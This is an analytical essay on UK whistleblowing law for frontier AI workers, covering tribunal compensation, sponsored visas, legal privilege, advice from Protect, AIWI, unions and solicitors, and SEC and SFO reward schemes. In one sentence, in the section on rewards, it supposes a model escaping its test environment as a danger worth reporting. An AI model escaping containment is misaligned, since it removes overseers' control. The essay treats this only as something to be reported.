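Even perfect figures on wins and losses would not measure how well the law protects people. Suppose 100 workers report a danger in each of two countries. In the first, employers fear the law and punish only five of them, all in ways that are hard to prove. The five sue and one wins, a success rate of 20%. In the second, employers punish 60 openly, but only ten dare to sue. Eight of them win, a success rate of 80%, even though workers there are much less protected than in the first country.

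The same problem affects British figures. Employers tend to settle claims they expect to lose, which leaves weaker ones for the tribunal. Nobody counts the workers whose employers did not retaliate because of the law, or those who saw what happened to a colleague and said nothing. A claimant can also be right about the danger and still lose. Vandekerckhove reports in *Making whistleblowing work for society* that tribunals in England and Wales between 2015 and 2018 did not always find for a whistleblower whose disclosure they had upheld. It would be better to follow everyone who reports a concern and record what happens to their job, pay and career over the next few years.

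### What a dismissed researcher could lose

The London researcher earns £150,000 a year. Suppose that, besides the shares she has already earned, she has £300,000 of shares vesting in equal parts over the next three years. Her employer sponsors her Skilled Worker visa. After her notice pay runs out, she spends a year looking for work, then takes a university job at £100,000 with no shares.

| Loss over three years | Amount before tax |
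|---|---|
| Salary during the year without work | £150,000 |
| Lower salary for the next two years | £100,000 |
| Unvested shares, at their value when she was dismissed | £300,000 |
| Injury to feelings | perhaps £30,000 |
| Total | £580,000 |

Tribunals routinely assess lost salary. She would have to show that she had looked for work, and the company might argue that she could have found a better job sooner. The tribunal would also estimate the chance that she would have left or lost her job anyway. If it put this at 20% throughout, it would reduce the £550,000 of pay and shares to £440,000. It could make a further reduction if she had contributed to her dismissal by breaking rules, and another of up to a quarter if she had made the disclosure in bad faith. She could recover the £30,000 only through a detriment claim.

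The shares are the most uncertain part. A private company has no daily share price, and by the hearing £300,000 of shares might be worth £900,000 or nothing. The share plan may say that employees who leave get no compensation for unvested awards. Section 203 of the 1996 Act voids terms that exclude the Act's protections, but the company could argue that the clause only defines what she was entitled to. The dispute is harder to resolve if the shares came from an American parent company that was not her employer.

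Some of the damage may last much longer than three years. In Chagger v Abbey National (2009), a discrimination case, the Court of Appeal held that an employer can be ordered to compensate a worker for the stigma of having sued it, if that stigma makes other companies unwilling to hire them. The researcher could rely on that ruling if competitors turned her away, though she would need evidence of their reasons.

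Her visa is more urgent. After a sponsor reports that a job has ended, the Home Office normally cuts the worker's permission to stay to 60 days. If it wrote to her on 1 March 2027, she would have to find another sponsor and apply by 30 April, or leave the country. That deadline would fall at least eleven months before she could expect a judgment, and she would have to explain to prospective employers why she had lost her job.

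Interim relief might pay a sponsored worker's rent but would probably not secure her visa, since sponsorship depends on her doing the job. A tribunal can compensate her for lost earnings after she leaves Britain, but it cannot extend her permission to stay or restore the years she built up towards permanent residence. Reinstatement two years later would not solve the problem either, and an employer can refuse to reinstate her if it pays extra compensation.

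A sponsored visa can discourage an employee from speaking even if the employer never mentions it. Colleagues with a Global Talent visa, which is not tied to one employer, face much less pressure, so two colleagues can face very different risks for making the same report. The Home Office could reduce the difference by letting sponsored workers stay in the UK while a tribunal considers a credible whistleblowing claim. In 2024, Australia began a trial of a visa for migrants with workplace claims. Employers might object that people would sue just to stay in the country, but the Home Office could require an independent adviser to certify that the claim was serious.

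### Retaliation that leaves little evidence

A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit may retaliate against a whistleblower without dismissing her. If she evaluates models, it could remove her access to the newest one and say that it was tightening security. This explanation would be believable because frontier companies do have to limit access. But an evaluator who cannot use the latest model falls behind within months, and a year later her manager could truthfully say that somebody else was better qualified for promotion.

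Losing access is a detriment, so the company would have to show why it removed hers. The best evidence would be a comparison with her colleagues. Her claim would look weak if the company had removed access from 40 people in the same week, but a tribunal might well infer retaliation if she was the only one of six testers to lose it. She can request her personal data under data protection law, which may produce messages about her, but her managers may have discussed the decision only in person.

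Decisions about promotions and bonuses are harder still to challenge, because companies make them by judgment and in private. An employee may not learn for months that somebody decided not to put her forward, although the time limit for a claim runs from the decision. If several incidents form a series, the limit runs from the last of them, so a slow decline in how she is treated can be easier to challenge than one isolated decision, as long as she keeps a dated record.

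Retaliation may continue after a whistleblower wins their case. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that after they won, their employer blocked promotions and changed their role so that they could not gain the experience they needed to leave. They could not return to the same judge to report this. They could bring a new claim, but would have to start again and join the queue.

Blacklisting is the hardest retaliation to prove, because another company carries it out. In 2009 the Information Commissioner discovered that dozens of construction firms had been using a secret list of more than 3,000 workers to reject applicants. Some workers were on it because they had complained about safety. The government responded with regulations in 2010, but these ban only lists that concern trade union membership or activities.

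A frontier company could blacklist a researcher without keeping a list, because the industry is so small that an executive could ask a friend at her old company what she was like. The friend might say that she was clever but "not a team player", and she would get a polite rejection. If she found out, she could sue her old company, but she could not sue the company that rejected her unless Parliament extended the Act to job applicants. A tribunal could then order disclosure of messages about her application, but this would be little help if the executive and the friend had only spoken in person.

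There is no evidence that frontier companies share names in this way, and some might be glad to hire a critic of a competitor. But an employee who thinks that companies might share names may still decide not to report a danger.

### Reforms and employers' objections

A reversed burden of proof would help claimants when the evidence does not settle why the employer acted. The Equality Act 2010 offers a useful model. If a claimant proves facts that could point to discrimination, the tribunal must find for her unless the employer proves otherwise. In a whistleblowing case, a tribunal that rejects the employer's reason may infer retaliation but does not have to. Parliament could require that inference, which would bring Britain closer to EU and American law.

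Employers object that it is hard to prove a negative, and that an underperforming employee could make a report to protect herself from dismissal. The first objection is not very strong, because employers already have to do this in discrimination cases and they control the records. The second is a real risk. A company that had documented her poor work before the report should be able to defend the dismissal, but a small firm with bad records might not.

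Reversing the burden of proof would also achieve less than people hope if Parliament kept the "main reason" test for dismissal. A company could admit that the report influenced its decision and still win by proving that missed deadlines were the main reason. Using the detriment test for both claims would solve this, and employees would no longer need to sue individual managers to get round the stricter test. Someone dismissed mostly for misconduct would then win her claim, which employers might object to, but the tribunal could reduce her compensation to reflect the chance that she would have been dismissed anyway. The government has shown little interest so far. Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill* describes a rejected amendment that would have let ministers widen the definition of unfair dismissal after a protected disclosure, but did not specify how.

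Interim relief becomes more valuable as the backlog grows. If the researcher got an order and her case took the average 59.6 weeks, she would receive about £172,000 in salary. The proposed 14 days would give her a more realistic chance to apply, but the judge would still have to think she had a "pretty good chance" of winning. A lower test, such as an arguable case plus evidence of hardship, would help more people.

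It would also cost employers more, and their objection is strong because they cannot recover the money if they win. Urgent hearings also take up judges' time, which would delay other claims. One compromise would be to extend the deadline now and lower the test later, with a limit on how long the payments last. Continued payments would give employers a reason to seek an early hearing.

A rule on unvested shares could avoid having to value them. The company would set aside the researcher's £300,000 of shares until the case ended, instead of cancelling them. If she won, she would receive those that would have vested by then, whatever they were worth, and if she lost, the company would get the shares back. Employers would say that such shares reward people for staying, and that a weak claim could tie them up for years. But setting shares aside costs much less than paying salary, and a judge could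 release them to the company early if the claim looked hopeless.

Existing penalties are far too small to influence a frontier company. Section 12A of the Employment Tribunals Act 1996 lets a tribunal fine an employer for an aggravated breach of a worker's rights, but the maximum is £20,000, less than seven weeks of the researcher's salary. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that penalties under this Act were inconsequential to large companies. The civil penalties in the 2026 consultation would not fix this because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they would enforce the proposed duty to have whistleblowing procedures.

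A penalty based on the group's worldwide revenue would be harder to ignore. The best argument against it is that employers often cannot tell in advance whether a report is protected, so they might be punished for an honest mistake. Parliament could limit the larger penalties to companies that retaliated deliberately or concealed evidence. Heavy penalties might also encourage more companies to settle privately before a tribunal made a finding, which would help the worker but keep the reported danger out of public view.

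A public enforcement body could deal with this by investigating even after a settlement. The Office of the Whistleblower that peers debated in 2025 could have made redress and interim relief orders, with an appeal to a tribunal, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers could instead use the Fair Work Agency, a new body that enforces rights such as holiday pay, since the Employment Rights Act 2025 allows it to bring some tribunal claims for workers. Either body could ask for access logs and messages within weeks of a complaint, before anyone deleted them. This would help most with blocked access and stalled promotions, where the worker may not have enough evidence to start a claim.

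Employers would worry about a body that investigates, accuses and then decides the remedy, and about how it would protect their secrets. It would be fairer to let the body investigate and bring cases but leave the decision to a tribunal. Those cases would join the tribunal's queue, so the government would have to appoint more judges for any of these reforms to work quickly. While the worker waited, the body could still help by preserving evidence and seeking interim relief, and a frontier company would find it harder to outlast a public authority than one unemployed researcher.

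## What charities, solicitors and unions can do

Advice helps most before the first report. A worker who first speaks to a solicitor after losing her job may already have told the wrong person, or copied documents that her employer can use against her. Suppose the London researcher has discovered that nobody ran the biological weapons test but hasn't told anyone yet. She could ring a charity, pay a solicitor, talk to a union official or contact a group that supports AI workers. She will probably want to know who might find out what she says. According to HCR Law, 36% of workers in a 2024 survey cited in the government's consultation said the risk to confidentiality was their main reason for not blowing the whistle.

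### Section 43D and legal privilege

Section 43D of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a qualifying disclosure "made in the course of obtaining legal advice". If the company dismissed the researcher for consulting a solicitor about the missing test, she could bring the same claim as if it had dismissed her for telling the head of safety. But the section does not make her conversation with the solicitor confidential.

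Legal professional privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with her lawyer, even to a court, so an AI company could not use a tribunal case to obtain an employee's emails with her solicitor. The privilege does not cover evidence that already existed, so test logs would not become privileged just because she had sent them to her solicitor.

Section 43D protects an employee who consults a solicitor only if the information she discloses meets the Act's basic conditions. If a tribunal decided that a missing test does not tend to show a listed wrong, the section would not protect her, even though she may have been asking the solicitor whether it does. Legal privilege would still cover her questions if she turned out to have no case, unless she wanted help with a crime or fraud.

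An employee seeking legal advice should use her own phone and email account. In Simpkin v Berkeley Group (2017), a finance director wrote a document for his solicitor on his employer's computer system. The High Court held that he could not claim privilege against the employer, because its policies gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality there.

Privilege is also limited to lawyers and people working under them. In Prudential v Special Commissioner of Income Tax (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants who advise on tax law. Section 43D requires the advice to be legal advice but does not specify who must give it, and tribunals do not seem to have settled most of the doubtful cases in the table.

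| Whom she consults | Section 43D | Legal professional privilege |
|---|---|---|
| British solicitor or barrister | Yes | Yes |
| Protect's advice line | Very probably | Probably, because a solicitor supervises the advisers |
| US lawyer | Probably | Yes |
| Union official | Doubtful, unless the official is getting advice for her from the union's lawyers | Only for communications with the union's lawyers |
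| Technical expert | Not if she contacts the expert herself; arguable if her solicitor needs the expert's help | Only once a legal claim is in prospect |
| AI support group | Only if it gives her legal advice | Only if a lawyer gives or supervises that advice |

The researcher might need a US lawyer to tell her whether SB 53 required the test, or whether the parent company can cancel her shares. English courts treat advice from foreign lawyers as privileged. The privilege in California's Evidence Code covers lawyers from any country, so her London solicitor's advice should also stay private if the company sues her in California.

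Consulting a technical expert is a bigger problem. She may want a biologist to tell her whether the missing test matters, but if she emailed one herself, she would have to meet the Act's strict conditions for telling an outsider. Letting her solicitor instruct the expert would be safer. Section 43D does not expressly require the listener to be the lawyer, so she could argue that it covers an expert whom the solicitor needs to advise her, although the section's heading, "Disclosure to legal adviser", counts against this. Privilege usually covers an expert's work only if a legal claim is reasonably likely and the work is mainly for that claim. Before she reports anything, nobody has retaliated against her, so there is probably no claim to prepare for, and the company might later obtain the expert's notes.

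### Protect's advice line

The whistleblowing charity Protect is the obvious place for the researcher to call first. It gives free, confidential advice in about 3,000 cases a year and accepts anonymous enquiries, according to AIWI's *Protect*, a profile in a directory for AI workers. Its advisers have legal qualifications or experience. They cannot represent the researcher, but they can tell her how a tribunal might see the missing test, help her raise it and put her in touch with a specialist lawyer.

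The phone line is open 28 hours a week, so 3,000 cases a year is about two per opening hour. It closes at 1 p.m. on Fridays, so an engineer who discovered a serious danger on a Friday night, hours before a release, would have to wait until Monday to speak to anyone there.

Protect does not specialise in technology, though it has published a *Tech Whistleblower Handbook* for the UK with The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. According to the profile, Protect also excludes cases that concern only the public interest, with no possible law-breaking. A strict reading would exclude some of the AI dangers that most need reporting. It probably would not exclude the researcher, because the 1996 Act covers dangers to health or safety and Protect advises on workplace concerns in every industry.

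In *Why we need new laws for whistleblowers*, Herman reports that Protect had advised more than 60,000 people by mid-2025. Sybille Raphael, then its legal director, told him that the law needed updating for AI and the gig economy. She was also worried about AI tools that can identify the author of an anonymous letter. An adviser can reduce this risk by helping the worker write in short, neutral sentences.

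Protect earns part of its income by training employers and helping them with their procedures. It works with hundreds of employers, according to Protect's *Consultation Responses and Policy Briefings*. In 2020 it agreed to run a free helpline for members of ICAS, the professional body for Scotland's chartered accountants. AI researchers have no equivalent body to arrange one, but frontier companies could jointly pay for a helpline staffed by people who understand model testing.

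### The AI Whistleblower Initiative and The Signals Network

AIWI offers a directory of organisations that help whistleblowers, an anonymous reporting system and guidance on avoiding traces that could identify the worker. The directory shows which cases each organisation takes, what it charges and whether people can contact it anonymously. AIWI has also run Third Opinion, which helps insiders ask an outside expert a question without revealing confidential information.

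The London researcher could use Third Opinion to ask how worrying it would be if a developer released a large model without a particular biological test. She would not have to name the company or describe its results, but an expert who knew of a recent release might guess which company she meant.

AIWI can help her find a British adviser, but it seems to do less work on British law. AIWI's *Policy* describes its work on EU rules and on proposals in California and Washington, and has no section on the UK. If she told AIWI staff what she had found and they were not giving her legal advice, the law would normally treat them as outsiders. They might keep what she said confidential, but a court could order them to hand over her messages.

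The US-based Signals Network helps whistleblowers find lawyers, psychological support and advice on dealing with the press. Its handbook with Protect is its clearest contribution in the UK. The network could also use its experience with journalists to help someone whose case is about to become public, but it could not replace a British solicitor.

### The solicitor's work

At their first meeting, the solicitor would separate what the researcher saw in the logs from what she only suspects, for example that her manager dropped the test to save time. He would probably leave the suspicion out of her report unless she had evidence for it. He might also advise her that the company could have broken section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act.

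That advice could help show that her belief was reasonable, even if the tribunal disagreed with it. But if she relied on the advice in evidence, she would probably have to waive privilege and let the company read the rest of the solicitor's advice on the subject. The solicitor may therefore suggest that she keep her own dated note of why she was worried.

The solicitor would then help her choose who to report to. The head of safety is legally the easiest choice, but a poor one if he was the person who skipped the test. The solicitor could suggest a board member, or explain why the UK Health Security Agency is more likely than the Health and Safety Executive to be the right public body. He could also ask the agency, without naming her, whether it would accept such a report.

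Section 43D protects what the researcher tells her solicitor, but not everything she might do to collect evidence. If she copied the whole test database, the company could discipline her and might sue her. She may also commit an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018 if she takes personal data without permission and has no defence. She could instead write down each file's name, date and location. If she later brought a claim, the solicitor could ask the company to preserve those files and ask the tribunal to order their disclosure.

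An employee who discloses classified material without authority, even to a solicitor, may be committing a crime under the Official Secrets Act 1989, so she should ask for authorisation before describing it.

If dismissal looks likely, the solicitor can prepare for the seven-day interim relief deadline by putting together a list of dates, copies of letters the employee is entitled to keep and a draft statement.

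### Settlement advice and improper clauses

Normally, a private settlement agreement can prevent an employee from bringing claims under the 1996 Act only if she has had advice from an independent adviser. Under section 203, the adviser can be a lawyer, or a union official or advice centre worker whose organisation has certified them as competent. The adviser must explain the agreement's terms and effect, including how it affects her right to go to a tribunal.

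Employers usually contribute to the cost, but often too little for a proper assessment of a whistleblowing claim. Grogan writes in *Can a union official give legal advice?* that employers in Ireland now quite normally pay €300 to €400 plus VAT. That could pay for a solicitor to explain a standard agreement, but not to investigate whether the researcher should give up £900,000 of shares.

The government has proposed that workers entering confidentiality agreements about harassment or discrimination should have written advice that includes the agreement's legal limits (HSF Kramer, 2026). A similar rule would be useful for safety concerns. The researcher could keep a page explaining that she may still report the missing test to a regulator, and reread it two years later, when she has forgotten what she was told.

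The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has issued a warning notice that also applies to employers' solicitors. It says they should not use non-disclosure agreements to prevent people from making protected disclosures, reporting crimes or cooperating with a regulator. They also should not include clauses they know to be unenforceable, or take unfair advantage of somebody who has no lawyer. A solicitor who breaks these rules can be fined or lose the right to practise.

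If an exit agreement told the London researcher that she could never speak to any authority about safety, she or her solicitor could report the lawyer who drafted it. This could be a stronger deterrent than section 43J, which only makes the clause void. But professional conduct rules do not bind an American lawyer or a human resources manager who sends out a standard form, and disciplinary cases are difficult. The best-known one concerned a London solicitor who had worked on Harvey Weinstein's 1998 agreements with two former assistants. A tribunal halted the case in 2021 because he was too ill.

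### Help from a union

A worker has a legal right to bring a colleague or union official to a disciplinary or grievance hearing, even if her employer does not recognise the union. She has no general right to bring a lawyer. The official can put her case, take notes and ask for an adjournment if a manager raises something new.

An employee takes a greater risk if she asks a union official for help before reporting. Protect notes that unions are a natural first contact for whistleblowers, but that the law does not clearly protect these conversations. If the company's whistleblowing procedure allows staff to report to a union representative, the Act treats telling the representative like telling the employer. Section 43D should apply if the official is only getting legal advice for her from the union's lawyers. Otherwise she would probably have to meet the conditions for telling an outsider,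 including that it was reasonable to tell the official.

A union can also raise a concern on behalf of many members, which may hide who discovered it, but union officials have to be careful with documents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes Morris v Metrolink, in which a union official was dismissed after keeping and circulating confidential information. He said he had used it for a collective grievance, and the Court of Appeal restored a finding that his dismissal was automatically unfair. Employment Cases Update's *Azam v Ofqual UKEAT/0407/14/JOJ* summarises a similar case that a union representative at the exams regulator Ofqual lost. She had sent confidential information to branch members after a manager told her not to. A union representative at an AI company who received test results would be much safer discussing them with a union lawyer than emailing them to members.

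Few frontier AI companies have a strong union presence. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over the company's military links. New rules on access to workplaces may help unions recruit members. The government expected them to take effect in October 2026, according to *Make work pay trade union right of access*.

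The separate union route in the 2026 consultation would be meant to let workers raise concerns early, Withers explain. Section 9 of Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Revised Acts, 2014) already does something similar by protecting a worker who seeks legal advice from a barrister, solicitor or trade union official. But the conversation must be about legal advice, and Grogan, writing about settlements, argues that unions give legal information instead. An employer could make the same argument against a worker who had only asked a union official whether to speak to her manager.

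The UK should avoid this by protecting disclosures made to get a union's advice or help with raising a concern, including non-legal advice. Employers might reasonably worry that a union would use a safety secret as leverage in a pay dispute. To address this, the law could leave the official under a duty of confidentiality and protect only the worker's request for help, not the union's later use of the information. Section 203 already lets certified union officials advise workers on giving up their claims, so it is hard to argue that officials are unsuitable advisers.

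Protect's proposed bill would also cover staff representatives and protect a representative who suffers for helping a whistleblower, for example by drafting a letter. A representative who works for the same AI company risks her own job by helping. Help from representatives would probably benefit agency staff and data workers more than senior researchers, who can more easily pay for a solicitor.

### Who pays

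An hour or two with a solicitor might cost the London researcher several hundred pounds, which she can afford on £150,000 a year. But Paterson, in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, puts claimants' legal costs in a tribunal claim as high as tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Each side in an employment tribunal normally pays its own costs. This protects the researcher from the company's bill if she loses, but she usually cannot recover her own costs if she wins. But the tribunal can order her to pay some of the company's costs if her claim had no reasonable prospect of success or she behaved unreasonably. Companies' lawyers sometimes send claimants alarming letters about this, and a solicitor can tell her whether the risk is real.

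Civil legal aid in England and Wales stopped covering most employment cases in 2013. It still covers discrimination, and exceptional funding is available where refusing it would breach somebody's human rights, but whistleblowers can rarely rely on it. Scottish legal aid is more generous and can pay for representation in some complex tribunal cases. The researcher would earn far too much to qualify while she was employed.

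A worker's home insurance may cover legal expenses. Insurers usually pay for an employment claim only if they think it is more likely than not to succeed, and may insist on choosing the solicitor until proceedings start. An insurer could easily take longer than a week to decide, and by then the deadline for interim relief would have passed. Unions also check whether a claim is likely to succeed before funding it, and often refuse to help with a problem that began before the worker joined.

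A solicitor might agree to work for a share of her compensation. In employment cases the law caps this share at 35%, including VAT. If she won £440,000 for lost pay and shares, the solicitor could take up to £154,000, and she might have to pay a barrister as well. A solicitor has little reason to offer these terms to someone who only wants to know whom to tell about a missing test, because there is no compensation to share until the company retaliates.

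The company has more money than the researcher and also pays less for the same legal work. Suppose each side's lawyers charge £100,000 plus VAT. A profitable company can normally reclaim the VAT and deduct the fees from its taxable profits, so at a corporation tax rate of 25% the fees would cost it £75,000. The researcher would pay £120,000 from her after-tax income. Some whistleblowers told Grant Thornton that they had less money, time and expertise than their employers, and that the process had tested their mental resilience. They may not be typical, since people whose concerns were resolved quickly were harder to find for the study.

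### Public funding and an independent body

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give whistleblowers access to free, independent information and advice. Britain leaves most of this to charities. *Appendices A to K* to Grant Thornton's review list changes that include legal advice and some financial security during a claim. The review did not assess what any of them would cost.

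Early advice would be cheap. Ten hours of a specialist solicitor's time at £350 an hour would cost £3,500, so the government could help 200 frontier AI workers a year for £700,000. Nurses and care workers may need this money more than well-paid AI researchers do, which is a good reason to fund advice for workers in every industry and to means-test help with tribunal claims. A levy on frontier companies could pay for the extra technical expertise that AI cases need.

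Protect's *The UK’s new anti-corruption strategy* proposes giving enforcement bodies a duty of care to whistleblowers, including support with tribunal claims and help defending lawsuits brought to silence them. This could work for a regulator with secure powers, but it would be awkward for AISI, which needs the companies' cooperation.

An independent body would be a better funder. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assist people with discrimination claims, and Parliament could create a similar power for whistleblowing. Protect's *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*, a joint letter with two other campaign groups, calls for an independent commissioner with enforcement powers. If the same organisation both advised workers and investigated companies, the researcher might wonder whose side it was on. The Dutch House for Whistleblowers deals with this by keeping its advisers separate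 from its investigators. The British government prefers an AI-assisted tool to an Office of the Whistleblower, but the tool could not negotiate with an employer or represent a worker at a hearing.

### Protected advice from technical experts

A solicitor or union official is unlikely to know whether skipping one biological test matters when a company has run ten others. The researcher may be unsure too, particularly if her job is to test for something else. Without an expert's view, she might report a harmless gap or keep quiet about a serious one.

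Parliament could extend section 43D to approved technical advisers. An independent body could keep a list of people with relevant expertise, check their links to AI companies and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The researcher could then describe the missing test to one of them with the same protection she would have with a solicitor. The law should also make the conversation privileged, because otherwise the company could obtain the adviser's notes if she brought a claim.

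Companies would object that this creates another way for secrets to leak, and that many of the best-qualified experts work for competitors or hope to. Both objections are reasonable. The adviser should not work for a rival, and should hear only enough to judge how serious the employee's concern is, which would exclude model weights and instructions for making a weapon. A short conversation could also benefit the company, if the adviser explained that another test had already covered the same danger.

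### Advisers with positions on AI policy

AIWI helps individual workers and also campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws. It offers to work with other groups on policy with or without public credit, so outsiders may not always know which proposals it has influenced. This policy work is legitimate, but AIWI's interests could differ from a worker's. For example, a quiet report to AISI might serve the worker best, while a newspaper story could help a campaign for new legislation. There is no evidence that AIWI has pushed anyone to go public.

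The same question arises with other advisers. Protect campaigns for reform and takes money from employers, so a worker may want to ask whether her employer is a client. A law firm might turn her down because it acts for an AI company or hopes to. If a philanthropist who wants AI development to slow down paid for her case, the company could portray her as part of a campaign. That would not defeat her claim, since the Act no longer requires good faith, but it could damage her credibility and make it harder for her to find another job.

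Refusing all such money would leave many workers without help, and a fund controlled by AI companies would have the opposite bias. Support groups would do better to name their funders publicly and tell each worker about any policy position that bears on her case. A solicitor must act in the client's best interests even when someone else pays. The funding agreement should state that the worker alone decides whether to settle or talk to the press. The funder does not need to see her evidence, because the solicitor can confirm that the case has merit without sharing it.

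## Whether whistleblowers should be paid rewards

A reward pays a worker for the information she reports. It differs from free advice and help with legal costs, which make it safer for her to report a danger, and from compensation, which a tribunal orders the employer to pay for her losses from retaliation.

If the London researcher's company thanked her for reporting the missing test and promoted her, she would have no loss to claim for, but a reward scheme might still pay her. If the company dismissed her and nobody fined it over the test, she could win compensation but would get nothing from most reward schemes, which pay a share of the fine.

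### The Serious Fraud Office proposal

The government wants the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) to reward people who report economic crime. The proposal follows *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026), the second report of an independent review chaired by the barrister Jonathan Fisher. According to Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026), Fisher noted that more than 700 UK nationals have reported possible misconduct to US authorities since 2012. Supporters of rewards conclude that Britain is losing information to countries that pay for it. That is plausible, but some of those people may have been reporting breaches of American law.

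Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation* (2026) sets out the main conditions for a reward. The information would have to be "significant and original" and lead to a successful outcome against a company, such as a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, a company avoids conviction by accepting terms that a judge has approved, usually including a financial penalty. The Serious Fraud Office would pay the whistleblower a percentage of the penalty, but only after any appeals had ended.

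The government has not chosen the percentage or decided whether to cap the payments. Comparable schemes typically pay between 10% and 30%, according to HCR Law. The amount would depend on how useful the information was, how promptly the person reported it and how much they helped investigators. Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026) mentions that it might also depend on whether the worker used their company's internal reporting system.

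A person could qualify for a reward without being a worker or having made a protected disclosure, so the self-employed tester in Bristol and a data worker in Nairobi could both be eligible. The government may exclude people who had a legal duty to report, took part in the offence, have a serious criminal conviction or obtained the information illegally. It should make clear that a safety researcher does not have a "legal duty to report" just because her job involves telling managers about dangers.

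If rewards excluded everyone who took part in the wrongdoing, the SFO could also lose some of its best sources. A researcher who signed a false safety statement under pressure may be the only person who can explain how it came about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay people like her a reduced reward.

The government is also considering two new criminal offences of knowingly making a false report under the scheme and harassing or intimidating somebody who uses it. According to Law Gazette, Fisher thinks the SFO is best placed to decide how to set the size of a reward. Slaughter and May report that the government is also considering giving this decision to the courts.

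Britain already has two smaller schemes. HM Revenue and Customs pays up to 30% of the tax a report brings in, if that is at least £1.5 million, and the Competition and Markets Authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Legal 500 finds little information on how well either has worked.

### The American model

The SEC scheme is the main model for the British proposal. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency must pay an eligible person who voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The awards in each case must total between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

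Suppose an employee reports that her AI company falsely told investors that outside experts had tested its model for biological risks. The SEC orders the company to pay $50 million and collects $40 million. The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of the amount collected in awards, or $4 million to $12 million. If it chose 20%, the total would be $8 million. If a colleague had later supplied important emails, the SEC might give him $2 million of that and the employee $6 million.

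The SEC pays rewards from a fund of sanctions collected from companies and people who broke securities law, but a whistleblower gets nothing unless the SEC collects money in their case. In the 2025 fiscal year, one person helped investigators understand complicated transactions and saved them a great deal of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

The table shows the last three fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The award figures for 2024 come from Solicitors Journal's *Paying for information*, those for 2025 from the SEC, and those for 2026 from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

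| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awards | Money the SEC obtained in enforcement cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 48 | more than $60 million | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | 65 | more than $158 million | $1.1 billion |

A few people receive most of the money. In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), which encourages people to make claims. That award was about a third of the year's total, and without it the average award would fall from about $2.4 million to $1.7 million.

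The recovery in 2026 may not last. Awards usually come years after a tip, so the sharp drop in enforcement money could reduce later payments. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) also sees signs that the SEC is becoming stingier, though she thinks it still strongly supports the programme.

### Why few AI safety reports would qualify

The London researcher would probably get nothing from the SFO for reporting the skipped biological weapons test. Skipping a voluntary test is not an economic crime, so there would be no conviction and no penalty to share. The same would apply to reporting a model that escapes from its test environment, or one that gives expert help with a nerve agent even though its developer has followed every rule.

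She would have a better chance of a reward if somebody had lied about the test to make money. The same is true of the security engineer who found that several hundred people at a supplier could copy a model's weights. If her company had told investors that only 20 people had access, and its executives knew this was false, the Serious Fraud Office might have a fraud case. If it had told investors nothing, the model would be just as easy to steal, but she would have no prospect of a reward.

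Since September 2025, a large organisation can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. Pinsent Masons explain that the offence covers fraud intended to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. An AI company could face a penalty if a sales manager lied to a bank about a model's security to win a contract, even if the directors did not know. It could also face one if an employee bribed an official to approve a model for government use.

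Even then, the SFO would have to take the case. It handled 167 whistleblowing disclosures in 2024–25 and opened only eight new investigations from all sources, according to Hogan Lovells. Its investigations have recently averaged about 4.3 years. If the engineer reported a fraud in January 2028, the investigation might end in spring 2032, and she would be paid only after any trial and appeal.

The SEC may be a more realistic route for staff of American companies, including those who work in London. It can act against private companies that mislead investors, as it did in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million. But it would pay for information about a danger only if the company had misled investors about it.

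Rewards can work for safety reports if a regulator can fine companies. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Britain could copy this for AI only after Parliament created safety duties and penalties.

Penalties would have to be large for a percentage reward to motivate employees to report. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking SB 53, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. That might not persuade a researcher with £900,000 of shares at risk.

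### Whether rewards bring in better information

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and American law gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered from frauds against the government. This suggests that rewards bring people forward, but healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and the study could not count frauds that nobody discovered.

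Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of money on whistleblowing. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a law-breaking manager. Rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. When the public did not understand the harm, participants were less likely to report if others could judge them. This may apply to frontier AI companies, since many AI dangers are hard for the public to understand, though participants in a laboratory risk far less than employees whose careers are at stake.

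Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees about how they would react to misconduct under different legal rules. They found that a reward could sometimes reduce reporting, particularly among people who already felt a strong moral duty to speak. This suggests that small rewards might discourage AI safety reports, since many safety researchers chose their work for moral reasons. However, the survey measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do if their job and income were at risk.

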